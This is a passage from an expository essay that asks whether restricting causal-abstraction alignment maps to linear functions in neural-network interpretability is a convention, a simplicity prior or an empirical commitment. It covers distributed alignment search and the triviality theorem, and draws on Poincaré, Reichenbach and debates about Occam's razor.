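# Linear alignment maps in causal abstraction: methodological convention or empirical commitment

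## Causal abstraction, alignment maps and the linear restriction

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps on lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers who have the network's weights can write out every step and still not know what algorithm the network follows. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler algorithm is a true description of a network. The description is true when interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network. If we change a quantity in the algorithm and make the corresponding change in the network, both must respond in the same way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gave the theory a general form and recast a wide range of interpretability methods in its terms.

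Networks suit this kind of test unusually well because experimenters can measure and set every number inside them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. The difficulty is deciding which change inside the network corresponds to changing a given variable of the algorithm. The function that specifies this correspondence is called the alignment map. Most published work allows only linear alignment maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

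### A task and three algorithms

The hierarchical equality task comes from psychology, where Premack introduced a version in 1983. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the two pairs show the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for A A B B, where both pairs match, and for A B C D, where neither does. It is no for A B C C, where only the second pair matches. Because the subject must judge a relation between relations, psychologists have used the task to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it and pigeons have not.

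An obvious algorithm checks whether the left two objects are equal, whether the right two are equal, and whether those two results agree. To run experiments on it, one writes it as a causal model, which consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and its mechanism is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Here the variables are the four objects, the left equality, the right equality and the answer. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and fixes the variable at a chosen value, which is then used to compute the variables downstream.

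Other algorithms solve the same task. One computes the left equality and then does the rest in a single step. Another copies the first object and leaves every comparison to the end. All of them give the right answer on every input, so we can tell them apart only by changing an intermediate variable during the computation.

### Interchange interventions

On the base input A B C C, the left pair differs and the right pair matches, so the three-comparison algorithm outputs no. On the source input D D E F, the left pair matches. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives the left equality the value it has on the source input. Both equalities are then true, so the output changes to yes. To intervene on the network, the experimenter runs the base input, replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds the left equality with the values that part has on the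 source input, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the output changes to yes, the network has passed one trial.

The algorithm that copies the first object makes different predictions. If the source begins with B, its one inner variable takes the value B, so the base A B C C is treated as B B C C and the output is yes. If the source begins with D, the output is no. A network that follows one algorithm should therefore fail some of the trials based on the other.

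Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. A score of 100% means that every swap tried had the same effect on both. A score of 50% on this task is no evidence of alignment, because a swap with no effect on the network can reach it. If matching and differing pairs are equally common, base and source agree about the left equality in half of the trials. The algorithm predicts no change in those trials, so they count as successes even when the swap does nothing.

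The general definition covers more than swaps. Write τ for the function that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω for the function that translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network when

τ(Run(network, i)) = Run(algorithm, ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that has a translation. Intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. In practice experimenters test only those interventions whose values some actual input can produce. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the resulting relation input-restricted, and their theorem, which comes below, concerns this version. The order of work matters too. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call it "what-then-where": the researcher first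 posits an algorithm and then searches the network for a place to put its variables.

### Why neurons are not enough

The simplest way to align a variable with a network is to assign it to a group of neurons, and sometimes this works. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for hierarchical equality on single bits, in which one neuron computes max(0, a₁ − a₂) and its neighbour computes max(0, a₂ − a₁). Both are zero when the left two bits match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. Together, these neurons represent whether the left pair matches, and two others do the same for the right pair.

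Training rarely produces anything so tidy, because gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to lower the error, tends to spread information over overlapping groups of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a toy network of two hidden neurons that computes whether two bits are both 1. Its first layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, and it outputs yes when the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. On the base input (0, 1) the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. An experimenter who thinks the first neuron holds the first bit will write 0.60 into it and expect a yes, since both bits should now be 1. But the hidden values now add up to 1.54, so the network outputs no.

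But if the experimenter first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the first bit. After swapping that coordinate and rotating the result forward again, the answer is yes. The experimenter missed the algorithm earlier because they looked for it along the wrong axes.

An alignment map generalises the turn. It is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations so that separate coordinates stand for separate variables of the algorithm. Because the function is invertible, the re-description loses no information, and the experimenter can convert the coordinates back into activations that the rest of the network can process. Some coordinates may belong to no variable. They carry whatever else the layer contains, and a swap leaves them at their base values.

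### Distributed alignment search

One can find the right rotation for two neurons by looking, but a layer of sixteen or several thousand requires a search. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which does this by gradient descent. Suppose the network has sixteen neurons per layer. The experimenter freezes its weights, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable may have, say eight for the left equality. The search then repeats the following steps.

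1. Run the base and the source through the network up to the chosen layer, and record the two activation vectors, *b* and *s*.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix *R*, which at the start is arbitrary.
3. Replace the first eight coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back, and let the remaining layers compute an output.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and note the answer it gives.
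6. Measure how far the network's output lies from that answer, and adjust *R* slightly so as to shrink the gap.

The search changes only *R*. Once *R* has converged, the experimenter measures IIA, preferably on input pairs not used in the search. Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, training each map on 1,280,000 interventions and testing it on another 10,000.

In symbols, let *P* be the matrix that keeps the first eight coordinates of a vector and sets the others to zero, and let *I* be the identity matrix. The activations after the swap are

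b′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rb + PRs].

The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, Rᵀ, so the formula simplifies to

b′ = b + RᵀPR(s − b).

The matrix RᵀPR projects vectors onto an eight-dimensional subspace of the layer's activation space. The swap projects the difference between source and base onto this subspace and adds the result to the base. If the algorithm has two inner variables, each has its own subspace, orthogonal to the other's, and each may take its value from a different source.

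The formula shows that a linear map requires the left equality to occupy a flat subspace that is the same for every input. Moving within that subspace must change the left equality and nothing else that the algorithm tracks. This restricts only the variable's location. Its values may lie in any arrangement within the subspace, because DAS evaluates a rotation only by the outputs it leads to.

In the original method, researchers also have to choose the number of coordinates by trial and error. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, had the search learn this number along with the rotation. On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the three-comparison algorithm in the network's first layer, where no assignment of the variables to neurons that they tried exceeded 73%.

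### Where linearity enters

The six steps do not require *R* to be a matrix. Geiger and colleagues define the swap for any invertible function, then assume that the function is a rotation. They note in a parenthesis that the method would also make sense for non-linear functions that are invertible and differentiable, but would be harder to implement efficiently. Later descriptions of DAS differ on whether the map is restricted to be linear. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) defines the map as multiplication by an orthonormal matrix, whereas *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines it as a learnable invertible function and does not mention linearity in the definition.

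The user supplies the class of admissible maps. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps, which might contain exactly the linear functions, all functions, or something else. Sutter and colleagues have a matching notion of abstraction relative to a class for the input-restricted case. The sentence "this network computes the left equality" is therefore incomplete until someone names the class.

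Sutter and colleagues compare three classes of alignment map in their experiments. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable must occupy its own set of neurons, and the search only has to choose which ones. Linear maps let each variable occupy a subspace that cuts across neurons. The linear maps actually used are orthogonal matrices, that is, rotations with or without a reflection; a general invertible matrix would also allow subspaces that are not orthogonal to each other. For non-linear maps they use reversible residual networks, or RevNets. A RevNet splits a vector into two halves and adds to each half in turn a non-linear function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original vector exactly. A variable can then occupy a curved surface, and more or wider layers allow more intricate curves.

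Each class of alignment maps fits a view about how networks store information. The identity map suits someone who thinks neurons are the natural units, and linear maps suit someone who accepts one of the several versions of the linear representation hypothesis.

A non-linear map can align an algorithm with a circuit where a rotation cannot. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a circuit for hierarchical equality with two inner variables. One holds the left equality. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable holds the right equality, but it is true exactly when the left equality agrees with the answer. An invertible map can therefore convert the pair (left equality, answer) into (left equality, right equality). This map is non-linear because agreement between two bits is not a linear function of the bits. Under this map, the three-comparison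 algorithm abstracts the circuit perfectly.

The success looks less impressive when one intervention is traced through. To flip the left equality while holding the right equality fixed, the experimenter changes the first of the new coordinates and then maps back. Mapping back requires a new value for the answer, which the inverse map computes by comparing the two equalities. The circuit only copies that value to the output, so the inverse map performs the algorithm's last comparison. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, and leave the question open at that point.

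### The triviality theorem

The trick works far beyond this one circuit. Philosophers met a relative of it decades ago, when Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked loose theories of what it takes for a physical system to compute something. If any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, then nearly every object carries out nearly every computation. Many philosophers thought that a demand for matching causal structure would block this conclusion. Sutter and colleagues proved that for neural networks it does not, so long as the alignment map may be any invertible function whatever. Their theorem holds that every algorithm is an input-restricted abstraction of every network, given five assumptions:

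- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images satisfy this. The real-valued vectors of the hierarchical equality task, strictly speaking, do not.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs, so that no layer erases a distinction between two inputs.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector from which the remaining layers would produce it, with no tie for first place.
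- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right causal order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task, and so agrees with the algorithm on every ordinary input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, satisfy the assumption that layers keep all inputs distinct with probability one when their weights are first set at random, ignoring the rounding of numbers in a computer. They also checked 1,280,000 random inputs to their small trained network, ten times over, and found no two with the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, though evidence they cite suggests it seldom does in practice.

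The proof starts from the fact that the real numbers are uncountable, whereas the activation vectors that inputs can produce at a given layer are countable. An unrestricted map can therefore give each vector a unique number in every coordinate, so that any single coordinate identifies the whole activation vector, and with it the input. A sufficiently long look-up table could then recover the left equality from the coordinate assigned to it, along with everything else about the input.

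In a swap, the coordinate for the left equality takes the serial number of the source, D D E F, and all the other coordinates keep that of the base, A B C C. No input produces this mixture, so whoever constructs the map can choose where its inverse sends it. The mixture determines the algorithm's answer, which is yes here because the left pair matches in the source and the right pair matches in the base. By the assumption about outputs, some activation vector makes the remaining layers produce yes. Because networks are continuous functions, all the vectors close to it do too. There are infinitely many of these, so every mixture can have its own, which keeps the map invertible. Repeating the construction at each layer gives an IIA of 100%.

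This construction requires only that the network's activations distinguish every input and that some activations trigger each output. The map sorts the activations by input and selects the outputs. The same construction works for the algorithm that copies the first object, and for any other algorithm that fits into the network and gets the task right. Because all of these algorithms pass the test, it can't show which one the network follows.

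Rotations lack this freedom. A rotation of sixteen coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, and the same values must work for all pairs of inputs. Once they are set, the swap formula determines where every mixture of base and source will land. Because a rotation can fail, its success carries some information. However, Geiger and colleagues achieved above-chance IIA with rotations even in untrained networks, when these were very wide.

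The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data or that a map learned on some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues themselves liken the construction to an extreme form of overfitting. When they tried to align the trained network with the algorithm that copies the first object, using 1,280,000 training examples, their RevNet never got past an IIA of 55%, even on those examples. With only 1,000 training examples, it passed 99% on the examples it had trained on, which suggests that it could memorise a small training set but not a large one. In other cases, RevNets reach almost perfect IIA on held-out data, even in language models with random weights, so the theorem is relevant in practice too.

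Causal abstraction is therefore informative only if the alignment map is restricted in some way. Sutter and colleagues add that without linearity, there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer linear maps to other restrictions, such as requiring each variable to sit in a single neuron or capping the size of a RevNet, so the choice of linearity needs a separate justification.

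## Four readings of the linear restriction

The justification a linear restriction needs depends on what researchers mean by it. They may use "encoded" as shorthand for "linearly encoded", which makes the restriction a definition. They may choose linear maps for convenience, because these take little computation to learn and invert. They may hold a simplicity prior, and so start out more confident in simple maps than in complicated ones. Or they may be committed to the linear representation hypothesis as a claim about how networks work. All four groups run the same search and report the same numbers, so the difference hardly matters while searches succeed.

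The choice of reading matters when a search fails. Suppose a team runs DAS on layer 5, IIA never rises above the score that a swap with no effect would get, and the team reports that it found no linear subspace for variable X. The search may have missed a good rotation, because gradient descent got stuck or because X needed more coordinates than the team allowed. Layer 5 may also not hold X at all, or it may hold X in a curved form that no rotation can isolate. The team can make a missed rotation unlikely by repeating the search with other settings, but it can't distinguish absence from non-linear encoding this way. What it should say about those two possibilities depends on how it reads the linear restriction.

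### One failed search, four conclusions

If the restriction is a definition, "layer 5 encodes X" means that X passes the interchange test in some linear subspace of layer 5. A definition can't be false, so this one needs no evidence about networks, though it should be clear and useful. If a team finds no such subspace and trusts its search, it should conclude that layer 5 doesn't encode X. It doesn't have to rule out a non-linear encoding, because the definition makes that a contradiction in terms.

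The conclusion then adds nothing to the failed search. In the circuit that stores the left equality and the answer, no rotation isolates the right equality, so by this definition the circuit doesn't encode it. Yet a later layer could compute the right equality by comparing the two stored values. The definition also makes the linear representation hypothesis a tautology. If only linear encoding counts as encoding, every network encodes its variables linearly, however it was trained.

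On the convenience reading, researchers use linear maps to save compute. Whether linear maps do so is an empirical question, and this reason for using them has weakened. Sutter and colleagues point out that RevNets are also easy to invert, so the saving is now mainly in training. If a team chose linear maps for this reason and failed to find X in layer 5, it should report that a limited search failed and draw no conclusion about the layer, because a search with more compute might still find X there.

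A simplicity prior leads to a graded conclusion. Suppose the team starts with a probability of 60% that layer 5 holds X linearly, 10% that it holds X non-linearly and 30% that it doesn't hold X, and that the search has a 90% chance of finding a linear subspace if there is one. If the search fails, the team multiplies each probability by the chance of failure in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Linear encoding falls to 13%, non-linear encoding rises to 22% and absence rises to 65%. Absence is still three times as likely as non-linear encoding, because the search was certain to fail in both cases. A prior can be badly chosen, though it isn't true or false in the way a claim about networks is. Anyone who uses this one needs to give a reason for trusting simple maps and a measure of simplicity that favours linear ones.

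The linear representation hypothesis, by contrast, can be false. If it covers all variables, one variable that a network uses in non-linear form refutes it, though a version about most variables would survive. Sutter and colleagues' rival hypothesis holds only that information *may* sit in non-linear subspaces, so linear discoveries could never count against it. A team committed to the linear hypothesis should conclude that X is absent from layer 5, and should reconsider if other evidence shows the network using X there. That evidence has to come from outside the restricted search, because a search that finds no linear subspace for X cannot show whether a non-linear one exists. Sutter and colleagues raise this problem and suggest comparing the results of different kinds of map.

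Their own experiments contain a real case much like the invented one. In their small network for hierarchical equality, linear maps aligned the left equality much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers. The drop disappeared with RevNets. On the definitional reading, the third layer encodes the left equality poorly, and the RevNet result is about something else. Someone who had used linear maps for convenience would say that RevNets, which take more compute, had found what the linear maps missed. Someone with a simplicity prior would think non-linear encoding more likely than before, by an amount that depends on how often RevNets succeed where there is nothing to find. A defender of the linear hypothesis would suspect, reasonably, that the RevNet did part of the computation itself, since the most complex RevNets also passed 80% IIA on networks of this kind with random weights.

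### Conventions in geometry

The definitional reading has a precedent in the philosophy of geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate allows exactly one parallel to a given line through a given point. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found consistent geometries in which it fails. In Lobachevsky's there are infinitely many such parallels, and the angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles. In Riemann's there are none, and the angles add up to more. Henri Poincaré (1902), in *Non-Euclidean geometries*, argued that it is meaningless to ask which geometry is true of space.

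Poincaré reasoned by elimination. If the axioms were truths that the mind can't help accepting, nobody could conceive of an alternative, yet Lobachevsky had built one. If they were experimental findings, they would be open to constant revision, and they would already be false, because experiments deal with solid bodies and no solid is perfectly rigid. So the axioms must be conventions, or "definitions in disguise". Experience guides the choice of conventions, but any choice that avoids contradiction is allowed. Asking whether Euclid's geometry is true is like asking whether the metric system is true. Poincaré thought Euclid's the most convenient, partly because solids roughly obey it and partly because it is the simplest, as a polynomial of the first degree is simpler than one of the second. The comparison with polynomials fits alignment maps well, since each coordinate that a linear map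 produces is a first-degree polynomial in the activations.

(The phrase about disguise has its own literature. Shipley, in *Poincaré on the Foundation of Geometry in the Understanding*, rejects the usual view that the axioms implicitly define their terms, and takes them to be assertions about groups of operations.)

Elsewhere in *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré explained how to keep Euclidean geometry as a convention whatever astronomers observe. A star's parallax is the apparent shift in its position as the Earth moves, and Riemann's geometry would lead one to expect a negative parallax. Astronomers who measured one could still keep Euclid by supposing that light doesn't travel in exactly straight lines, and Poincaré was sure that everyone would prefer this. Physicists eventually chose otherwise. *Hypothesis and convention in Poincaré's defense of Galilei spacetime* (Walter, 2009) calls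 his effort to save Euclidean geometry from relativity "quixotic". Einstein, in *Geometry and Experience*, traced the disagreement to whether the bodies of geometry are identified with practically rigid ones. He wrote that those who refuse to identify them will not easily escape the convention of keeping Euclidean geometry as the simplest.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew the line between convention and fact in a different place. In *The Philosophy of Space & Time*, Reichenbach (1957) imagines a glass surface with a hump in the middle and an opaque plane beneath it. Rulers on the glass cast shadows on the plane. A force stretches or shrinks every ruler on the plane to match those shadows, so the plane's inhabitants measure a hump too. If the force were heat, they could detect it, because copper and wood expand by different amounts. But what Reichenbach calls a universal force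 affects all materials alike and passes through every wall, so they could not detect it this way.

The question of whether the plane "really" has a hump therefore has no answer until someone defines when two distant lengths are equal. Reichenbach calls such a rule, which ties a concept to a physical thing, a coordinative definition, and holds that it is "arbitrary, like all definitions". Once the rule is chosen, we can find the geometry by measurement. On this view, according to *Reichenbach on Convention*, the axioms of geometry are factual and only the coordinative definitions are conventional.

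As with "equal in length", someone has to define "encoded" before anyone can test whether layer 5 encodes X. The linear restriction can serve as that definition, and experiments can then show whether layer 5 meets it. This supports the definitional reading better than Poincaré's version does, because only the test is conventional, and the results are still factual.

### Keeping linearity by changing the variables

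Researchers can keep the linear restriction whatever an experiment shows, just as Poincaré's astronomers can keep Euclidean geometry, by changing the algorithm's variables. The circuit that has no linear subspace for the right equality has one for the left equality and one for the answer. If we replace the right equality with the answer, every variable has a linear subspace. Some such replacement always exists. In the extreme case, we treat the whole activation vector of layer 5 as a single variable. Its linear subspace is the entire space, and its effect on the output is whatever the remaining layers compute. The algorithm then does little more than restate the network. Useful changes are less drastic, such as the one researchers made for a network trained on the board game Othello.

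However, changing the variables alters what a researcher claims about the network, whereas changing the geometry and the optics together changes no predictions. Poincaré's dictionary translates each theorem of Lobachevsky into a theorem of ordinary geometry. For example, it translates "plane" as a sphere that cuts a fixed plane at right angles. The two algorithms for hierarchical equality are not equivalent in this way. In the three-comparison algorithm, flipping the left equality flips the output. In the algorithm that stores the answer, flipping it changes nothing, because the output only copies the answer. The non-linear map between the two sets of variables is like a dictionary, except that it does part of the computation.

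Changing the variables may also mean abandoning the original question. The three-comparison algorithm began as a hypothesis about how a subject solves the task. A team that replaces its variables with ones that happen to be linear is no longer testing that hypothesis, so it doesn't learn whether the network computes the original algorithm.

The choice of map can also have detectable effects, like heat and unlike a universal force. Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map on sentences in which one named person gives or says something to another, and a language model must name the recipient. IIA was low when they tested the map on names that weren't in the training sentences. Experiments can thus show that a map works only for the inputs it was trained on, which no experiment could show of a unit such as the metre or the foot.

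Reichenbach's objection to Poincaré applies here too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach*, he held that observation tests physics, coordinative definitions and geometry as a package, and that the package as a whole selects a non-Euclidean geometry. For layer 5, the package is an algorithm that contains X, a rule that X must be linear, and the assumption that the search works. The failed search counts against the three together. A team may keep the rule by decree, but it then has to give up the algorithm or the assumption that the search works.

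### What published work assumes

Few authors say which reading they adopt. Sutter and colleagues come closest to stating the empirical one when they write that linear maps "may be advised" for researchers who have reason to believe that the linear hypothesis holds for the features they want to extract. They see no a priori reason to expect this, since networks compute non-linear functions. They also hold that anyone who uses linear maps implicitly assumes the hypothesis. This seems too strong, because a researcher who looks for a linear subspace and finds one has assumed only that there might be one. The researcher would need the hypothesis to conclude from a failed search that X is absent.

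Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the class of maps open. They observe that researchers studying arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and syntax in language models assume that linear maps can identify the causal structure, "if it is present at all". That assumption could rest on a definition or an empirical commitment, since either would let researchers conclude that the structure is absent when linear maps fail to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also mention a heuristic from neuroscience that information a linear readout can recover is probably easy for the next stage of the system to use. Because a heuristic can fail in particular cases, this one best fits the reading of the linear restriction as a prior. Some neuroscientists have objected to the heuristic on the grounds that linear maps are too permissive, and others on the grounds that they are too restrictive.

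Other papers state the restriction without explaining it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* follows its general definition of alignment functions (AFs) with "We restrict our considerations to linear AFs". All four readings fit that sentence, so readers of such a paper can't tell what a failed search would have meant.

### Blocking triviality and picking out the right alignment

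The linear restriction has two purposes, which its defenders often don't distinguish. The first is to keep the test from being trivial, so that an algorithm can fail it. The second is to identify the alignment that shows how the network itself carries the variable.

A convention can block triviality, because we can choose a sufficiently narrow class of maps without any evidence about how networks store information. The rule that each variable must have its own neurons blocks triviality as well as linearity does, but under that rule we cannot find the first bit in the toy network that rotates its input by 20 degrees. Linear maps may likewise block triviality but miss the right alignment, which we could find only with some wider class of maps.

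A high score with a linear map also doesn't guarantee that the alignment is right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses a geometric argument to show that a swap can create activations that no ordinary input produces. Suppose that ordinary inputs produce activation vectors that fill a disc of radius *r*. If a swap takes its first coordinate from a source at the right-hand edge and its second from a base at the top, the result lies √2·*r* from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge is. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it may also activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. If that pathway happens to produce the output that the algorithm predicts, IIA rises even though the alignment doesn't describe how the network normally works. The same paper reports that swaps with a version of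 DAS do move a language model's activations away from their natural distribution.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept any class of maps for implementation, because even a contrived map gives an experimenter control over the network in principle. But they think a good explanation also needs variables "native to how the system works", which should help to predict behaviour on new inputs. On this view, whether linear maps find such variables depends on the network.

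A follower of Poincaré would reply that the right alignment is just the one that passes the agreed test, so a convention serves both purposes. But then they can't say that the neurons-only rule gave the wrong verdict on the toy network, only that it was less convenient there. Opponents will argue that a network's later layers respond to its activations in a definite way, which an alignment map may or may not match. If they are right, linearity can pick out the right alignment only if evidence, or at least a defensible prior, supports it.

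## The argument from simplicity

Simplicity may be a reason to use only linear alignment maps, even for researchers who don't want to assume anything about how networks store information. Under Occam's razor, we should prefer the simpler of two theories when nothing else separates them, and scientists usually apply this principle without running an experiment first.

1. Causal abstraction needs some restriction on alignment maps, since without one every algorithm passes the test.
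2. Among the adequate classes of map, researchers should choose the simplest.
3. Linear maps are the simplest adequate class.
4. A preference for simplicity needs no empirical support.

If the argument is sound, researchers are justified in using only linear maps without any evidence about networks, even if the linear representation hypothesis is false. But "adequate" and "simple" each have several meanings, and the premises are plausible under different ones.

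### Other ways to block triviality

The triviality theorem is good evidence that causal abstraction needs a restriction, but it doesn't show that the restriction must limit how complicated a map may be. A researcher could instead set a stricter test for success, such as requiring a map to keep working on kinds of input that weren't used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two further options from the philosophical debate over triviality: admitting only network states that count as natural in some metaphysical sense, or admitting only maps that respect an independent theory of what the network's states represent. Either option might admit a complicated map and exclude a simple one.

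One can also deny that the theorem is bad news. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare it with a family of results, including one by Conant and Ashby (1970), according to which any agent that behaves in a certain way must contain a corresponding internal structure. People usually welcome such results. On this view, the theorem's proof gives an experimenter a method, in principle, for controlling the network in the terms of any algorithm that fits. But the method works equally well for all of these algorithms, so it doesn't help a researcher find out which one the network follows. That researcher does need to restrict the maps, though nothing so far requires restricting them to simple ones.

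### Working rules and beliefs

Under the methodological version of Occam's razor, scientists should adopt the simpler theory for their work. Under the epistemic version, they should believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes the two because they need different defences. Ease of use is a good reason to adopt a theory but not a reason to believe it. Elliott Sober writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand, but that this doesn't show that simplicity has any bearing on truth.

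Sober also distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". John Stuart Mill held that if hypothesis A is enough to explain some event, there is no point in adding hypothesis B, which leaves open whether B is true. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan went further. By his canon, we should deny that an animal has a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour.

The team that searched layer 5 for a linear subspace for X and found none faces the same choice. If it adopted linear maps as a working rule, it should take no position on whether layer 5 encodes X non-linearly. To say that layer 5 doesn't encode X at all, it needs a razor of denial, and so a reason to think that networks tend to have simple encodings. The claim that simplicity needs no empirical support is most plausible for working rules, but a working rule can't justify the conclusion that layer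 5 lacks X.

Some philosophers hold that simplicity is evidence of truth and that nothing more basic explains why. Richard Swinburne calls this an "ultimate a priori epistemic principle". Sober once suggested that asking why simplicity should count may be like asking why one should be rational, which may have no non-circular answer. If they are right, the fourth premise is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an a priori defence of simplicity can be hard to distinguish from no defence at all.

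The linear restriction would be hard to justify even on Swinburne's principle, which applies only when other things are equal. If a linear map and a RevNet both align X with layer 5, the principle favours the linear map. But if only the RevNet does, other things aren't equal and the principle doesn't apply. The linear restriction goes much further than breaking ties, because it excludes the RevNet before anyone has compared the two.

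Others trust simplicity because of experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes Einstein as writing that "our experience hitherto justifies us in believing" that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas. Sober thinks the appeal to experience has to be local. On his view, parsimony may be reasonable in different fields for unrelated reasons, and those reasons usually include empirical assumptions about the subject matter. If so, a defender of linear maps needs to say what about neural networks makes simple encodings likely.

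### Simplicity as a guard against overfitting

Statisticians have a more concrete reason to care about simplicity. Suppose we have twenty measurements, each slightly wrong, and want to find the curve behind them. A straight line has two adjustable parameters. A parabola has three, so it always fits at least as well. A polynomial with twenty can pass through every point, but it fits the errors along with the pattern and will usually predict new measurements badly. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike worked out how to estimate the accuracy of a family of curves on new data from its fit to the old data and its number of parameters.

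Malcolm Forster and Sober brought this result to philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). The traditional view was that data can't show what form a curve should take, so prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must settle it. Forster and Sober replied that Akaike's estimate lets the data themselves support a conclusion about the form. This seems to be what the argument needs, because it justifies simplicity by a theorem rather than by taste.

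Akaike's criterion picks the family with the highest value of

log L − k,

where L is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The Bayesian information criterion charges more for each parameter. It picks the family with the highest value of

log L − (k/2) log n,

where n is the number of data points. For the 1,280,000 interventions on which Sutter and colleagues trained each map, half of log n is about 7, so the Bayesian criterion charges seven times as much.

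As a rough illustration, suppose a rotation of sixteen coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers and a non-linear map has 10,000. Suppose also that the non-linear map raises the average log-likelihood by 0.01 per trial, which is like raising the probability of the right output from 90% to about 91%. The total log-likelihood gain over all the trials is 12,800. Akaike's criterion subtracts 9,880 for the extra parameters, so the non-linear map scores better. The Bayesian criterion subtracts about 69,000, so the rotation scores better. Forster and Sober see no conflict here, since one criterion may be a guide to accurate prediction and the other to probable truth. But whether layer 5 holds X in a linear subspace is a question about truth, so a criterion that is only a guide to prediction won't settle it.

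Both criteria penalise the number of parameters, not curvature. For example, the maps that first cube every activation and then apply a rotation are all invertible and non-linear. For sixteen neurons, this class has 120 adjustable parameters, the same number as the rotations, so it receives the same penalty. We can build such a class from any fixed invertible non-linear function. The overfitting account therefore supports classes of low capacity, meaning classes that can't fit just anything, and infinitely many of these are non-linear.

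In wide layers, linear maps may not even have the fewest parameters. Specifying a subspace that fills half of a layer of 4,096 neurons takes about 4.2 million numbers, while a small RevNet, with one block whose two functions each pass through 64 hidden units, has about 530,000 parameters. A defender of linearity could fairly object that parameter count is a crude measure of capacity, and that a RevNet can do more with each parameter. We could instead measure capacity by what a class of maps can fit, as researchers who trained probes had already tried to do, but this requires experiments on networks, and linear maps might not come out best.

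The worst of the triviality problem persists on new data, where statistical overfitting would show up. Sutter and colleagues used an eight-layer RevNet to align a 410-million-parameter language model with an algorithm for naming the recipient in a sentence. They got nearly perfect IIA on held-out sentences at every stage of the model's training, and even before training began, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. A researcher who judged maps purely by their predictions on such sentences would have to accept this one. Rejecting it requires thinking that a map can predict well and still misdescribe the network.

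Forster and Sober themselves raised another difficulty, the sub-family problem. Suppose a search through a large class of RevNets turns up a map with an IIA of 99%. We can define a new class that contains only this map. It has no adjustable parameters and fits as well as the large class did, so it scores better on both criteria. But the comparison is flawed, because we chose the new class by looking at the data. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) argues that weighing fit against simplicity leads to desirable inferences only among models that one has a positive reason to consider, independently of the current data. Researchers surely have such a reason to consider linear maps. But the reason can't be that the maps do well on this trade-off, because the trade-off only makes sense once there is an independent reason to consider them.

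Sober's *Ockham's Razors* (2015) describes a second way in which simplicity can matter. Sometimes the data are more probable if the simpler hypothesis is true, and then they favour it by the ordinary standards of evidence. For alignment maps, the argument might be that rotations rarely succeed by accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rotation passes the test in 90% of the networks that hold X and in 5% of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that the network holds X by 18. If a large RevNet passes in 99% of the networks that hold X and in 90% of those that don't, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. A linear success can therefore be stronger evidence than a non-linear one. This is a good argument, and in practice probably the best one for starting with linear maps. But it applies equally to any other class of maps that rarely succeeds by accident, and we have to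 test maps on real networks to find out how rare such accidents are.

### Simplicity as a prior

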